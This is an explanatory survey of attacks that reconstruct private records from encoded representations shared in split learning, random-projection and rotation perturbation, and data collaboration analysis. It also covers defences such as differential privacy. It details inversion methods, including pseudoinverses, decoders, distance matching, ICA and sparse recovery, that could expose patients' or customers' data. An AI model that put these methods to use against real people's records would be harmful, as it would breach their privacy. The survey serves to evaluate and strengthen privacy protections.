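# Reconstructing private records from shared low-dimensional representations, and the defences tested against it

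## What participants share, who sees it, and why it can be inverted

In collaborative learning, several organisations or devices train or run a machine-learning model together while each keeps its own raw data. Hospitals are the usual example. One hospital may have too few patients with a given disease to train a reliable model, and privacy law or its own contracts may stop it from sending patient files elsewhere. In the methods covered here, each participant transforms its records with an *encoder*, which may be a single matrix or the first layers of a neural network. It then sends the result, called a *representation*, which usually has fewer numbers per record than the original. *Inversion*, or reconstruction, means estimating the original record from its representation.

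Whether a shorter representation protects a record depends a good deal on what the recipient already knows about the encoder and the kind of record that went into it, even though 25 numbers cannot in general determine 784.

### Who sends what to whom

In the simplest arrangement, each participant uploads once. *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues, 2026) calls this one-shot representation sharing. Each participant applies its encoder to every row of its table and sends the encoded rows, with the labels to be predicted, to a central analyst, who stacks the rows and trains a model on them. The analyst therefore holds a representation of every record, while participants see nothing of each other's. In standard federated learning, by contrast, participants exchange model updates over many rounds.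 *Accuracy and Privacy Evaluations of Collaborative Data Analysis* (Imakura, Bogdanova and colleagues, 2021) examines a version of one-shot sharing in which every participant may use its own encoder. The analyst uses shared reference records to align the uploads and sends the trained model back.

Split learning involves much more traffic. The client runs the first layers of a neural network on its own data and sends the output of the last one, the *cut layer*, to a server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic form, in which the server finishes the computation, works out how the error would change if the client's output changed, and returns that gradient so that the client can adjust its layers. The server receives output from the same record repeatedly, each time from a slightly different version of the client's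 layers. In the U-shaped form, the client also keeps the final layers, so predictions stay with the client, but the server still receives the cut-layer output.

Split inference divides the work between client and server in the same way, but after training has ended. The client encodes a new record and sends the output to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns an answer. The client and server exchange no gradients, but the company that runs the server has often supplied the whole model and so knows the encoder exactly.

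All of these can work with participants who hold the same kind of record about different people. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns about the same people. Shabbir and colleagues give the example of a bank and an e-commerce platform that build a credit-scoring model together. Each party encodes its own columns, and a server combines each person's partial representations.

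### What an attacker may have

Most attacks in this field assume an *honest-but-curious* recipient, which follows the protocol and then tries to learn what it can from what it received. Besides the representations, the recipient may hold any of the following.

| Resource | How the attacker might come by it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder | It supplied the model, or someone leaked a shared transform | Calculating backwards, or searching for an input that gives the observed output |
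| Queries to the encoder | An open interface, or a copy of the client's software | As many input–output pairs as it has records to feed in |
| Known pairs | A leak, or its own records passed through the same encoder | Estimating the encoder, or learning a decoder |
| Auxiliary data | Public records of a similar kind | Filling in what the encoder discarded |
| A colluding participant | Bribery, a breach, common ownership | That participant's records and encoder, and anything the participants share among themselves |
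| Control over training | The server in split learning sends back misleading gradients | Pushing the client's encoder towards one that is easy to invert |

An attacker seldom has exactly one of these. Query access together with auxiliary data supplies known pairs, and collusion can too. Nosaka and colleagues point out that a scheme with several participants creates known pairs itself, since every participant knows its own records and encoder and the analyst holds all the uploads. Older work on data perturbation had little reason to consider this, because a single owner published the transformed data and an attacker had to find known pairs outside the scheme. If all participants use the same secret transform, a single colluder lets the analyst invert everybody's data. The analyst also keeps the uploads, so a leak years later does the same damage.

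Attackers' auxiliary data varies in how closely it matches the target data. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that recover a model's training data, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish data from the *same* distribution as the target (such as pictures of the same person) from data that is merely *similar* (such as other faces, when the attacker knows the targets are faces). The distinction also applies to representations. At the extreme most favourable to the attacker, Lumbut and Ponnoprat (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Leakage in Dimensionality Reduction Methods via Reconstruction Attack*, assume an "informed adversary" who knows every record in the dataset except one. Few real attackers know that much, but a method that withstands this attacker should withstand those who know less.

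*Decoy* (2026) reports an attack that uses only the uploaded representations and the range in which the private values lie, with no encoder, pairs or auxiliary data. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and estimates the private value from one of them. Across four time-series datasets, the error was about 0.67 times that of always guessing the middle of the range, both for a random linear projection and for a learned nonlinear encoder. A secret rotation gave slightly less protection, with a ratio of 0.61. These results show partial leakage, far short of recovering records. The scoring also favoured the attacker somewhat, because the method cannot distinguish a series from its mirror image and the evaluation counted whichever fitted better.

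### Inverting a linear encoder

Write a record as a row x of d numbers, and let the encoder multiply it by a matrix F with d rows and h columns, where h is smaller than d:

y = xF

The standard way back is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written F⁺, which gives the estimate

x̂ = yF⁺ = xFF⁺

The matrix FF⁺ is a projection that keeps the part of x in the span of F's columns and removes the part orthogonal to them. The attacker therefore recovers the first part exactly and learns nothing about the second, x(I − FF⁺). When the columns of F are orthonormal, F⁺ is the transpose, Fᵀ.

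For example, suppose each record has three numbers, and F keeps the first and replaces the other two with their sum divided by √2. The record x = (2, 3, 1) becomes y = (2, 4/√2) ≈ (2, 2.83). The pseudoinverse returns the 2 unchanged and assigns 2.83/√2 ≈ 2 to each of the other coordinates, which gives (2, 2, 2). This preserves the sum of the last two numbers but loses their difference. The records (2, 4, 0) and (2, 0, 4) have the same representation as (2, 3, 1), so someone who has only y and F cannot tell them apart.

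Now suppose the attacker knows that in records of this kind the second coordinate is always three times the third. The two add up to 4, so the second is 3 and the third is 1, and the attacker has recovered (2, 3, 1) exactly. F is still non-invertible because it sends many triples to the same output, but only one of those triples obeys the rule. In general, if all the records can be written as x = cV, where V has k rows and c is a list of k numbers, then y = cVF, and the attacker can solve for c whenever VF has rank k. That requires h to be at least k. Recovery therefore depends on the number of ways in which the records vary, which for images or medical measurements is usually far smaller than the number of columns in the table. The number of columns itself hardly matters.

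Real data follow looser rules than "three times the third", and an attacker can exploit even a crude one. Imakura and colleagues consider someone who has stolen F and also the average record μ, and who fills the gap with the corresponding part of the average:

x̂ = yF⁺ + μ(I − FF⁺)

In the example, an average record of (5, 3, 2) would move the guess from (2, 2, 2) to (2, 2.5, 1.5), which is closer to the truth but not exact. They tried this on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with ten participants holding 100 images each and PCA reducing 784 pixels to 25 numbers. For the worst-protected image, the error was 7.36 × 10⁻⁶ of the image's own length, so the copy was almost perfect. Their other counts imply that nearly a quarter of the images were recovered with an error below 10 per cent. They also argue that a stolen encoder cannot be used to recover exact records, because it reduces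 the number of dimensions. But this reduction gives little protection to a record that lies almost entirely along the columns of F, and PCA chooses those columns to fit the participant's own records.

### When the encoder is unknown or nonlinear

An attacker who does not have F can estimate it from known pairs. Stack n known records as the rows of a matrix A and their representations as the rows of B, so that B = AF. Each pair supplies one equation for each column of F, and each column contains d unknowns. Least squares gives

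F̂ = A⁺B

With d linearly independent records and no noise, F̂ equals F. If the encoder also adds an unknown constant to every record, recovery requires one more pair. In *Nonlinear Data Integration via Kernel Methods for Data Collaboration Analysis*, Suetake, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) state the requirement more cautiously, saying that the number of leaked records should be well above the number of features. That is sensible in practice because real records tend to resemble one another, so they provide fewer independent equations than their number suggests.

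Fewer pairs can still be enough. Suppose the attacker in the example knows neither F nor the rule, but has two leaked records, (1, 3, 1) and (1, 6, 2), with their representations, (1, 2.83) and (1, 5.66). The target's representation, (2, 2.83), is three times the first representation minus the second. The same combination of the records gives 3 × (1, 3, 1) − (1, 6, 2) = (2, 3, 1). This is a better reconstruction than (2, 2, 2), which was the result of knowing F in full, because the leaked records carried information about the encoder and, implicitly, about the rule that records obey.

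This calculation is a simple *decoder*, a function that maps representations back to records and is learned from known pairs. Suetake and colleagues test two methods. One estimates F and applies its pseudoinverse, and the other regresses records directly on representations. Their attacker has 300 leaked pairs, too few to determine F for images of 784 pixels.

A nonlinear encoder f generally has no single matrix that reverses it, so the attacker replaces the matrix with a neural network D and fits it in much the same way, adjusting its weights to minimise the sum of ‖D(f(x)) − x‖² over the known pairs. Suetake and colleagues use a network with only one hidden layer of 128 units. An attacker without leaked pairs or queries can sometimes create training pairs by running the reduction method on data they already have, as Lumbut and Ponnoprat do to train their decoder. A decoder trained on squared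 error tends to return the average of all the records that could have produced a given representation. For images, that average looks blurred, which is one reason later work uses generative decoders that output a single realistic candidate.

Someone who knows f can skip the training and search for an input whose representation matches the observed one. Shabbir and colleagues write the search as minimising L(f(x*), z) + λR(x*) over candidate inputs x*, where z is the observed representation, L measures the mismatch, and R penalises candidates that do not look like real data, such as images with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. R serves the same purpose as "three times the third" above.

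How closely the auxiliary data must resemble the target has to be determined by experiment. *Difficulty in estimating visual information from randomly sampled images* (2020) compares attackers who all know a projection that keeps randomly chosen pixels. The pseudoinverse and a regression trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, both did badly. Regressions trained on two other image sets gave low errors, but one of them failed to recover what distinguished one class of image from another.

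### Scoring a reconstruction

That last result is an instance of a wider difficulty, which is that the usual scores measure different things and often disagree.

*Pixel error*, or its equivalent for a table, averages the squared differences between original and reconstruction. Image papers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher means closer. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns instead of isolated pixels and, as *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) explains, runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. That paper describes SSIM as highly consistent with human perception, but a later study found that it matched human judgements of privacy poorly. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) attacked 14 image classifiers and had people judge whether they could recognise the reconstructions.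 They then compared the ranking of classifiers by leakiness under each score with the ranking from the human judgements, using Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Tau was only 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS, which compares images by the features a trained network extracts from them. The attacks started from gradients, not representations, but the weakness lies in the scores, so there is little reason to expect a different source of leakage to remove it.

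A given change in pixel error can also matter very little or a great deal. On the error scale used in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), most reconstructed digits were wrong at 0.85, and all six of the examples shown were right at 0.65. In a table, the average error over forty columns can look reassuringly large even when the one column with the diagnosis is reconstructed correctly.

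*Label match* measures how often a separately trained classifier assigns the true label to a reconstruction. Suetake and colleagues, for example, use a random forest trained on 5,000 original images. This is closer than pixel scores to measuring what an image means, and in the study by Sun and colleagues a good classifier also agreed better with human judges, with a tau of 0.70 (0.50 for a weaker classifier). But a reconstruction can get the right label without recovering the record. The six correct digits just mentioned were blends of other images, none of them close to the target. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), a decoder produced pictures typical of the right class, but their PSNR of 12.4 dB was slightly below the 12.6 dB that the average image of that class would have scored.

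Classifiers are also easy to fool. Wen and colleagues show images resembling random noise that a classifier assigned to the intended class with over 0.9 confidence. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, collected reconstructed faces that did not look like the target person and found that the usual evaluation classifiers identified between 74 and 98 per cent of them as that person. For unrelated real photographs, the rate was below 1 per cent. Those attacks tune an image until a classifier assigns it to the intended class. Scores are probably less inflated for a decoder that does not use a classifier, but it is still worth inspecting the reconstructions by eye.

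*Identity linkage* measures whether a reconstruction points to a particular person. Nosaka and colleagues give a face-recognition network a reconstructed face and ten reference photographs, one of them a different picture of the same person, and count correct picks over 1,000 such line-ups. Random guessing would be correct 10 per cent of the time. They reduce each face from 12,288 numbers to 400 with a public matrix F before applying any secret transform, and decode with Fᵀ. When the attacker knew the secret transform and there was no added noise, the network picked the right person in 55.7 per cent of line-ups on one dataset and 60.2 per cent on another. These percentages depend on the number of reference photographs and the network used, and they do not measure what else the picture reveals, such as a hospital bed in the background.

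For text, the natural score is *exact token recovery*, the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker recovers exactly and in the right position. It is stricter than any image score, and in one way too strict, because a faithful paraphrase counts as a failure. It also weights all tokens equally, so an attack that recovers nine tokens in ten gets the same score whether it missed the patient's name or only some commas.

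### Differential privacy

Every score above describes how well some particular attack did. Differential privacy is a property of the release itself. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) gives the rough idea, that any single individual's data should "have little effect on the outcome of the analysis". Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

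Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one person's record for another's changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. The definition does not depend on what the attacker knows or how it computes, so the bound holds against auxiliary data, collusion and attacks not yet invented. A fixed encoder without noise does not satisfy the definition in any useful sense, however well it has held up in tests, because an attacker can distinguish with certainty between two records that have different representations.

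Imakura and colleagues, by contrast, adopt a privacy definition for dimensionality reduction that requires a minimum distance between a record and its reconstruction by a specified method. The worked example meets such a requirement if the method is the pseudoinverse, since (2, 2, 2) is some way from (2, 3, 1), but an attacker who knows the rule recovers the record exactly. Experiments with several attacks are similarly limited to the attacks tried. Nosaka and colleagues describe the leakage found in their own tests as "a lower bound, not a privacy guarantee", and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, argue that purely empirical work cannot separate the merit of a defence from the computational limits of the attack used against it.

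The guarantee requires a lot of noise when participants upload a representation of each record, because the noise has to hide what makes one record different from another. Suppose the first coordinate of the example can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and a participant wants to release it with ε = 1. The standard Laplace mechanism adds noise with an average size of 10, as wide as the whole range. Averaging over 10,000 people shrinks the noise to about 0.14, so the average is still usable even though the individual values are not. A model that needs hundreds of coordinates per person has to split the same ε across all of them, which adds more noise to each and lowers accuracy. Differential privacy also allows an analyst to learn patterns common to the whole population. For example, an analyst can learn from properly noised data that the second coordinate is always three times the third without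 violating the guarantee, then use that rule to help reconstruct any record that someone else releases without noise.

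## Random projections and rotations of tabular data

When a participant multiplies every record by a secret matrix and adds no noise, the protection depends on how hard it is to undo the multiplication. This method comes from privacy-preserving data mining, a field that tries to extract patterns from a table without exposing its rows. Around 2000, researchers in the field added an independent random number to each entry, which hides single values but lets an analyst recover the distribution of a column. Within a few years, others showed that an attacker could often filter out the noise. The noise also moved each entry separately, so similar records did not reliably stay close together.

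In *Random Projection-Based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining* (2006), Liu, Kargupta and Ryan proposed protecting data by multiplying it by a random matrix. Two data owners agree on a secret random seed and use it to generate the same matrix, R. Each multiplies its own table by R and gives the product to a third party for analysis. A related method uses a rotation matrix. In *Geometric Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Outsourced Data Mining*, Chen and Liu trace this method to a 2004 proposal for clustering and their own 2005 work on classification.

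### Why distances survive

Many standard methods, including most kinds of clustering and nearest-neighbour classification, never need the entries of a table. They need only the distances between its rows. A rotation (more generally, an orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect) satisfies RRᵀ = I. If two records x and z become xR and zR, their inner product is

(xR)(zR)ᵀ = xRRᵀzᵀ = xzᵀ

which is what it was before. Lengths, angles and distances all follow from inner products, so they survive exactly, and a clustering program finds the same clusters in the published table as in the original.

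A random projection also reduces each record x from d values to h. The matrix R now has d rows and h columns, and its entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The owner publishes y = xR/(σ√h). The expected value of RRᵀ is hσ²I, so the inner products of the published records equal those of the original records on average. For records with Euclidean length one, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the error in an inner product is at most 2/h.

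The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers all pairs of records at once. For any s points, some map to h dimensions keeps every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

h ≥ 4 ln s / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The formula does not depend on the original number of columns, which makes the lemma attractive for very wide data. It is of little use for an ordinary table, because with 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, h has to be about 7,900, and few tables have that many columns.

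Projection often works better than the lemma guarantees. Liu and colleagues reduced 600 time series from 60 readings each to 10 numbers, and clustering then put only 4.33 per cent of them in the wrong group. Reducing a table of iris flowers from four measurements to two lowered classification accuracy from 94.67 to 86.67 per cent.

### The case for privacy

An attacker who learns a rotation can undo it completely, since x = yRᵀ. The analyst could do this if one of the two owners gave them the matrix. Liu and colleagues argue that a projection is safer because it leaves fewer equations than unknowns. They also prove the stronger result that if d is at least 2h − 1, every equation an attacker can form by combining the published numbers involves at least h of the unknown entries. An attacker who knows R therefore still cannot compute any entry exactly.

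They then ask how good an approximation could be. Their attacker multiplies y by Rᵀ and rescales, which gives an estimate of each entry x_i that is right on average, with variance

(2x_i² + the sum of the other entries squared) / h

This attack is a poor one, although Liu and colleagues treat it as the worst case for privacy. Its expected squared error, summed over all d entries, is (d + 1)/h times the squared length of the record. Since h is smaller than d, guessing zero for every entry would give a smaller error. The pseudoinverse, which the same attacker could also compute, has an expected squared error of only (1 − h/d) times the squared length. That is half the squared length when h is half of d, and close to zero when h is close to d.

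The proof about exact values has a different limit because it assumes the entries could be any real numbers. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the attacker knows that the entries are all 0 or 1, that the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and that the published number is 0.9. All three entries must then be 1. They respond that the attacker would not normally know the weights.

### Matching distances to known records

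Chen and Liu call distance preservation the "unique benefit and also the major weakness" of rotations. The weakness is clearest when the attacker knows a few of the original records. In *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009) suppose that the owner rotates a table, shuffles its rows and publishes it. A few people in the table pool their own records, but they do not know which published rows are theirs, so they do not yet have known pairs of original and rotated records.

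The attackers begin by comparing lengths and distances. If a known record has length 7.3, its published version must too, and if two known records are 2.1 apart, their published versions must be as well. The attackers search for assignments of known records to published rows that preserve all these lengths and distances. If a set of known records fits in only one way, that assignment must be correct. If it fits in several, they drop a record and try again. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of known records, but real records seldom have the same length or lie the same distance apart, so the search rules out most wrong assignments quickly.

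The attackers now have pairs of original and published records. If these include d linearly independent records, least squares gives the matrix, which the attackers can invert to recover every other record. With only k independent pairs, where k is less than d, many orthogonal matrices still fit. The attackers pick one of these at random and use it to reverse the target's published row. Whichever matrix they pick, they recover exactly the part of the target that lies in the span of the known records. The remaining part has the right length but a random direction.

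This makes the chance of success a matter of geometry. Let q = d − k be the number of dimensions left undetermined, and let r be the distance from the target x to the span of the known records. The true remainder and the guessed one are two points on a sphere of radius r in q dimensions. Giannella and colleagues count a breach when the error is at most ε times the length of x, which happens when the angle between the two points is no more than

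θ = 2 arcsin(ε‖x‖ / 2r)

For q of 2 or more, the probability of a breach is the share of the sphere's surface within that angle of the true point:

ρ = ∫₀^θ sin^(q−2)(t) dt / ∫₀^π sin^(q−2)(t) dt

If ε‖x‖ is at least 2r, the whole sphere is close enough and ρ is 1. If q is 1, the only candidates are the record and a mirror image of it, so ρ is one half unless the mirror image is also close enough. (For q of 3 or more, Giannella and colleagues print the exponent as q − 1, which would give half of an ordinary sphere only 0.39 of its surface. With twelve undetermined dimensions the slip changes the result by about 0.02 at most.)

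For a table with three columns and one known record, q is 2. If the target has length 10 and lies 2 units from the line through the known record, and the attackers accept an error of 15 per cent, or 1.5 units, then θ is about 44 degrees and ρ is about 0.24. If the target were within 0.75 units of the line, they would be certain to succeed. The attackers can calculate this before choosing a victim, because the published data preserves lengths and distances.

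The main test used 18,668 records of printed letters, each with 16 numerical attributes. With four known records, the breach probability was 1 at an error of 15 per cent and still above 0.8 at 7 per cent. The attack took under 30 seconds on a laptop. On 100,000 synthetic records with 100 Gaussian columns, the probability stayed near zero until the attackers knew roughly 60 records, then rose sharply to 1.

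These probabilities are for the record the attackers judged most exposed, and a typical record is safer. Some of the accuracy on the letters probably also comes from similarities between the records. Their attributes are all non-negative, so the records point in broadly similar directions, and an estimate with an error within 7 per cent of a record's length can still miss a fair part of what distinguishes that record from the others.

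Adding the same secret constant to every record hardly helps, because the attackers need only one more known record. Chen and Liu also add noise, which changes the distances between records and makes exact matching unreliable, but it makes the mining inexact too. A random projection also changes the distances. Giannella and colleagues leave extending their attack to projections for future work, and expect the attack to become easier as the owner keeps more dimensions to preserve accuracy.

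An attacker who knows no actual record may still have a sample from the same population. Giannella and colleagues describe an earlier attack that uses such a sample. It computes the principal components of the sample and of the published table, then matches them. A rotation changes the main directions of variation but not the amount of variation along each one, so the direction of greatest variation in the published table corresponds to the direction of greatest variation in the original. The attack needs a much larger sample than the four records above.

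### Unmixing the columns

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs neither known records nor a sample. The standard example is a party where several people talk at once and several microphones each record a different mixture of the voices. ICA recovers the separate voices from the recordings alone. Each column of a rotated table is likewise a mixture of the original columns, with the entries of R as the mixing weights.

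It works because mixing makes data look more Gaussian. A weighted sum of several independent quantities tends to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so the attacker looks for the combinations of published columns whose distribution is *least* Gaussian. Those are likely to be original columns. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan list four conditions for full separation:

- the original attributes are statistically independent
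- at most one of them is Gaussian
- there are at least as many published columns as original ones
- the mixing matrix has full rank.

A rotation always meets the last two conditions. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the attack on four signals mixed by a random 4 × 4 matrix and recovered the shapes of all four.

ICA cannot recover the order or scale of the columns. Doubling a column and halving its weights in the mixture gives the same published data, and so does swapping two columns along with their weights. An attacker may therefore recover a column of patients' ages without knowing that it represents age, what units it is in, or whether its sign is reversed. Anyone with a rough idea of the age distribution could probably work out all three.

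Dependence between attributes is a bigger obstacle to ICA. Height and weight are correlated, so ICA applied to a table containing both will at best find some underlying factors that produced them. Gaussian attributes are harder still to recover. If the original data form a round Gaussian cloud, the cloud looks the same under every rotation, so ICA cannot identify the original axes. Xu, Guo and Chen (2012), in *Building Confidential and Efficient Query Services in the Cloud*, use this property by reshaping each column into a bell curve before applying a secret matrix. Their proof that ICA then fails assumes that the columns are *jointly* Gaussian. Reshaping them one at a time does not ensure this, so the proof does not cover every table the method can be applied to. Their method also does not preserve distances, since it is designed to answer range queries.

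Projection instead violates the third condition. When Liu and colleagues reduced the same four signals to two mixtures, ICA recovered none of them. They prove that if d is at least 2h − 1, no linear filter can separate out even one original column. They concede that nonlinear methods may still identify the matrix, up to order and scale, if the attributes are independent and none is Gaussian.

An attacker who knows some of the original records can apply ICA separately to those records and to the published table, then pair components with similar distributions to determine their order and scale. Mohaisen and Hong (2008), in *Mitigating the ICA Attack against Rotation Based Transformation for Privacy Preserving Clustering*, tried this on pen-stroke data with 10 per cent of the records known. They report an accuracy of 45.7 per cent in one place and as high as 89.2 per cent in another for the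 same fraction, without explaining the difference. Ten per cent of a table is far more than the handful of records that distance matching needs.

Mohaisen and Hong defend against the attack by cutting the table into parts and rotating each with its own matrix. The attack did worse against this, but the rotations don't preserve distances between records in different parts, so ordinary clustering of the whole table fails. They suggest the method for narrower tasks, such as comparing two websites' access logs day by day, where both sites use the same matrix for the same day.

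### Sparse records and a known matrix

An attacker who has learned the projection matrix, through ICA or from a colluding owner, still has fewer equations than unknowns. But many tables consist mostly of zeros. A hospital may list hundreds of diagnosis codes, of which a patient has three, and each of a shop's customers buys only a small fraction of its products. The attacker may be able to recover records like these despite the missing equations, because most of the unknowns are zero.

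Suppose a record has four entries and the attacker knows the matrix R, whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The published record, leaving out the scaling, is y = (3, 6). The pseudoinverse gives (0, 1, 1, 2), which is consistent with y, but so are infinitely many other records. If the attacker also knows that only one entry is non-zero, y must be a multiple of a single row of R. Only the last row works, since (3, 6) = 3 × (1, 2), so the record is (0, 0, 0, 3). This R satisfies the condition under which Liu, Kargupta and Ryan proved that no entry can be computed exactly, because 4 is more than 2 × 2 − 1. Their proof is correct, but it assumes that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the data.

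Suppose each record has at most s non-zero entries. If two different records had the same projection, their difference would have at most 2s non-zero entries and would project to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2s rows of R is linearly independent, which is virtually certain for a random Gaussian matrix when h is at least 2s. In principle, six projected values therefore determine the record of a patient with three diagnoses out of a possible 500.

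Finding the right record by trying every combination of entries soon becomes too slow. The usual shortcut is to choose, among all records that fit, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In the example, (0, 1, 1, 2) has a sum of 4 and (0, 0, 0, 3) has a sum of 3, the lowest of any record that fits. This search is a linear programme, which a laptop can solve for thousands of columns. It needs somewhat more than 2s published numbers to be reliable. If the small entries are close to zero but not exactly zero, the reconstruction is approximate.

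Sang, Shen and Tian applied the idea to this kind of data publishing in *Reconstructing Data Perturbed by Random Projections When the Mixing Matrix Is Known*. They add statistical knowledge about the attributes, such as their means and variances, to find the most probable record that fits. In simulations reported in *Effective reconstruction of data perturbed by random projections*, Sang and colleagues (2012) achieved "high recovery rates" and outperformed reconstructions based on principal component analysis. A simulation can be set up to suit the attack's assumptions, and attributes in a real table are seldom independent. Still, an owner with sparse data should assume that anyone who obtains the matrix can recover much more than the pseudoinverse suggests.

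### A separate projection for each device

In *On Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning for Internet of Things* (2020), Jiang, Tan and colleagues avoid the risks of a shared matrix by having each device draw its own Gaussian matrix and keep it secret. The device projects its training records with this matrix and uploads the results with their labels. The coordinator trains one neural network on the uploads from all devices. To get a prediction later, a device projects the new record with the same matrix. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, projected 4,285 images in under a second, while a federated-learning method took 367 seconds of computing.

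Because the matrices are independent, devices that collude with the coordinator reveal their own data but nothing about an honest device's matrix, even if every other device colludes. The scheme does not protect a device whose own records leak. Jiang and colleagues assume that the coordinator never obtains pairs of original and projected records from an honest device, and acknowledge that with enough of them it could train a decoder. The coordinator may also be able to analyse a device's uploads together, since they all use the same matrix. Without compression that matrix is square, so ICA is possible in principle, although image pixels are too strongly correlated to suit it. An anonymous network could hide which uploads come from the same device, but Jiang and colleagues leave it optional because of the extra load on small devices. Their experiments measure accuracy and computational load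 but not privacy, which they support only by argument.

Giving each device its own matrix reduces accuracy. The projections no longer preserve the distance between records from different devices, and the network has to learn what a handwritten 7 looks like under every device's matrix.

| Data | Accuracy without projection | Accuracy with a separate projection per device |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.7% | 96.87% with 40 devices, 86.18% with 400 |
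| Spam e-mail features | 96.52% | 96% with 1 device, 83.25% with 200 |
| Spoken digits | 98.24% | 95.27% with 10 devices, 86.21% with 50 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 80.6% with 1 device, lower with more |

Jiang and colleagues divided a fixed set of records among the devices, so the decline in accuracy is partly due to each device having less data. With 400 devices, each contributes only 150 digits. Accuracy might be higher in a deployment where each new device added as much data as the last. Pooling was still more accurate on average than training a separate network for each device. On the photographs, even a single projection reduced accuracy by more than 14 points, which suggests that the scheme suits simple data.

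They also compare projection with adding Laplace noise to each record for differential privacy. On the digits, noise with ε = 100 gave 86.6 per cent accuracy, about the same as projection with 400 devices, and ε = 10 gave 11.4 per cent, close to random guessing. People could still read the digits at ε = 10, whereas the projected images looked like static. They also assume a device's matrix has leaked and choose the noise level that gives the same expected error per pixel for both methods. In that comparison, projection gave 94.82 per cent accuracy and noise gave 12.86 per cent.

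This comparison favours projection too much. The expected error comes from the variance formula of Liu, Kargupta and Ryan, which applies to the weak attack with Rᵀ. Jiang and colleagues keep 783 of 784 dimensions in this test, so someone with the matrix could use the pseudoinverse to recover each image with a typical error of about 4 per cent of its length. The noise results also look odd. The network guesses at random on digits people can read, so it was probably trained badly, and Jiang and colleagues say they did not tune it for any particular method. The digits should not have been readable either, because splitting ε = 10 across 784 pixels requires noise averaging 78 times a pixel's full range. They seem to have set the noise for one pixel at a time, which gives a far weaker guarantee for the whole image. The comparison still shows that independent projection keeps simple data useful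 with little overhead, though the method has no privacy guarantee of its own.

In an earlier scheme, the coordinator sent the same public vectors to every device and used the returned projections to learn how to estimate the lost distances between records on different devices. Jiang and colleagues reject this scheme because it gives the coordinator known pairs of vectors and projections. If the coordinator sends the vector (1, 0, …, 0), the device returns the first row of its secret matrix, and d such requests reveal the whole matrix.

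## Institutions that align their projections with shared reference records

If every participant draws its own secret matrix, a colluder can reveal only its own, but the uploads then have no common coordinate system and a model trained on them loses accuracy. Data collaboration analysis keeps the separate encoders and is meant to recover the lost accuracy. The participants agree on a set of made-up or public reference records, called *anchor data*, and each encodes these along with its private records. Because everyone has encoded the same anchors, the analyst can work out how one participant's representations correspond to another's.

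Imakura and Sakurai proposed the method in *Data Collaboration Analysis Framework Using Centralization of Individual Intermediate Representations* (2020), with hospitals as a main example. *FedDCL* (2024) lists extensions to survival analysis, causal inference and novelty detection. *Single-Round Clustered Federated Learning via Data Collaboration Analysis for Non-IID Data* (2026) still builds on the basic protocol.

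### From separate encoders to one model

The protocol has five steps:

1. The participants create r anchor records, which form a matrix A with r rows and d columns. They share A among themselves and keep it from the analyst.
2. Participant i picks a secret encoder F_i and applies it to its private table X_i and to the anchors, which gives X_iF_i and B_i = AF_i.
3. It sends both results to the analyst, with the labels for its private records.
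4. The analyst compares the encoded anchors, computes an alignment matrix G_i for each participant, and converts the private uploads to X_iF_iG_i.
5. The analyst stacks the aligned rows, trains one model on them, and returns the model together with G_i. The participant can then encode a new patient with F_iG_i and run the model itself.

*Data Collaboration Analysis with Orthonormal Basis Selection and Alignment* (Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues, 2024) describes a common choice of encoder, which takes the main directions of variation in the participant's own data and mixes them with a random rotation. The analyst receives the labels unaltered, so the scheme protects only the other columns. If the label is a diagnosis, the analyst sees every patient's diagnosis, without a name attached.

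To align the uploads, the analyst places the matrices B_1, B_2 and so on side by side and uses a singular value decomposition to find Z, the h columns that best summarise them all. Least squares then gives G_i = B_i⁺Z, which brings each participant's encoded anchors as close as possible to Z. In 2021, Imakura and colleagues proved that if all the encoders keep the same directions in the data, the resulting model makes the same predictions as one trained on the pooled records after a single shared reduction. Hospitals that each run PCA on their own patients will satisfy this condition only roughly.

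Alignment is easiest to follow with encoders that only rotate and shift. Suppose each record has two numbers and the anchors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Hospital 1 rotates everything by 90 degrees anticlockwise and then adds (1, 2), so its encoded anchors are (1, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 2). Hospital 2 rotates by 180 degrees and then adds (5, 0), which gives (5, 0), (4, 0) and (5, −1). The two sets of encoded anchors form triangles of the same shape, so the analyst can lay the second on top of the first by rotating it 90 degrees clockwise about (5, 0) and then moving that corner to (1, 2).

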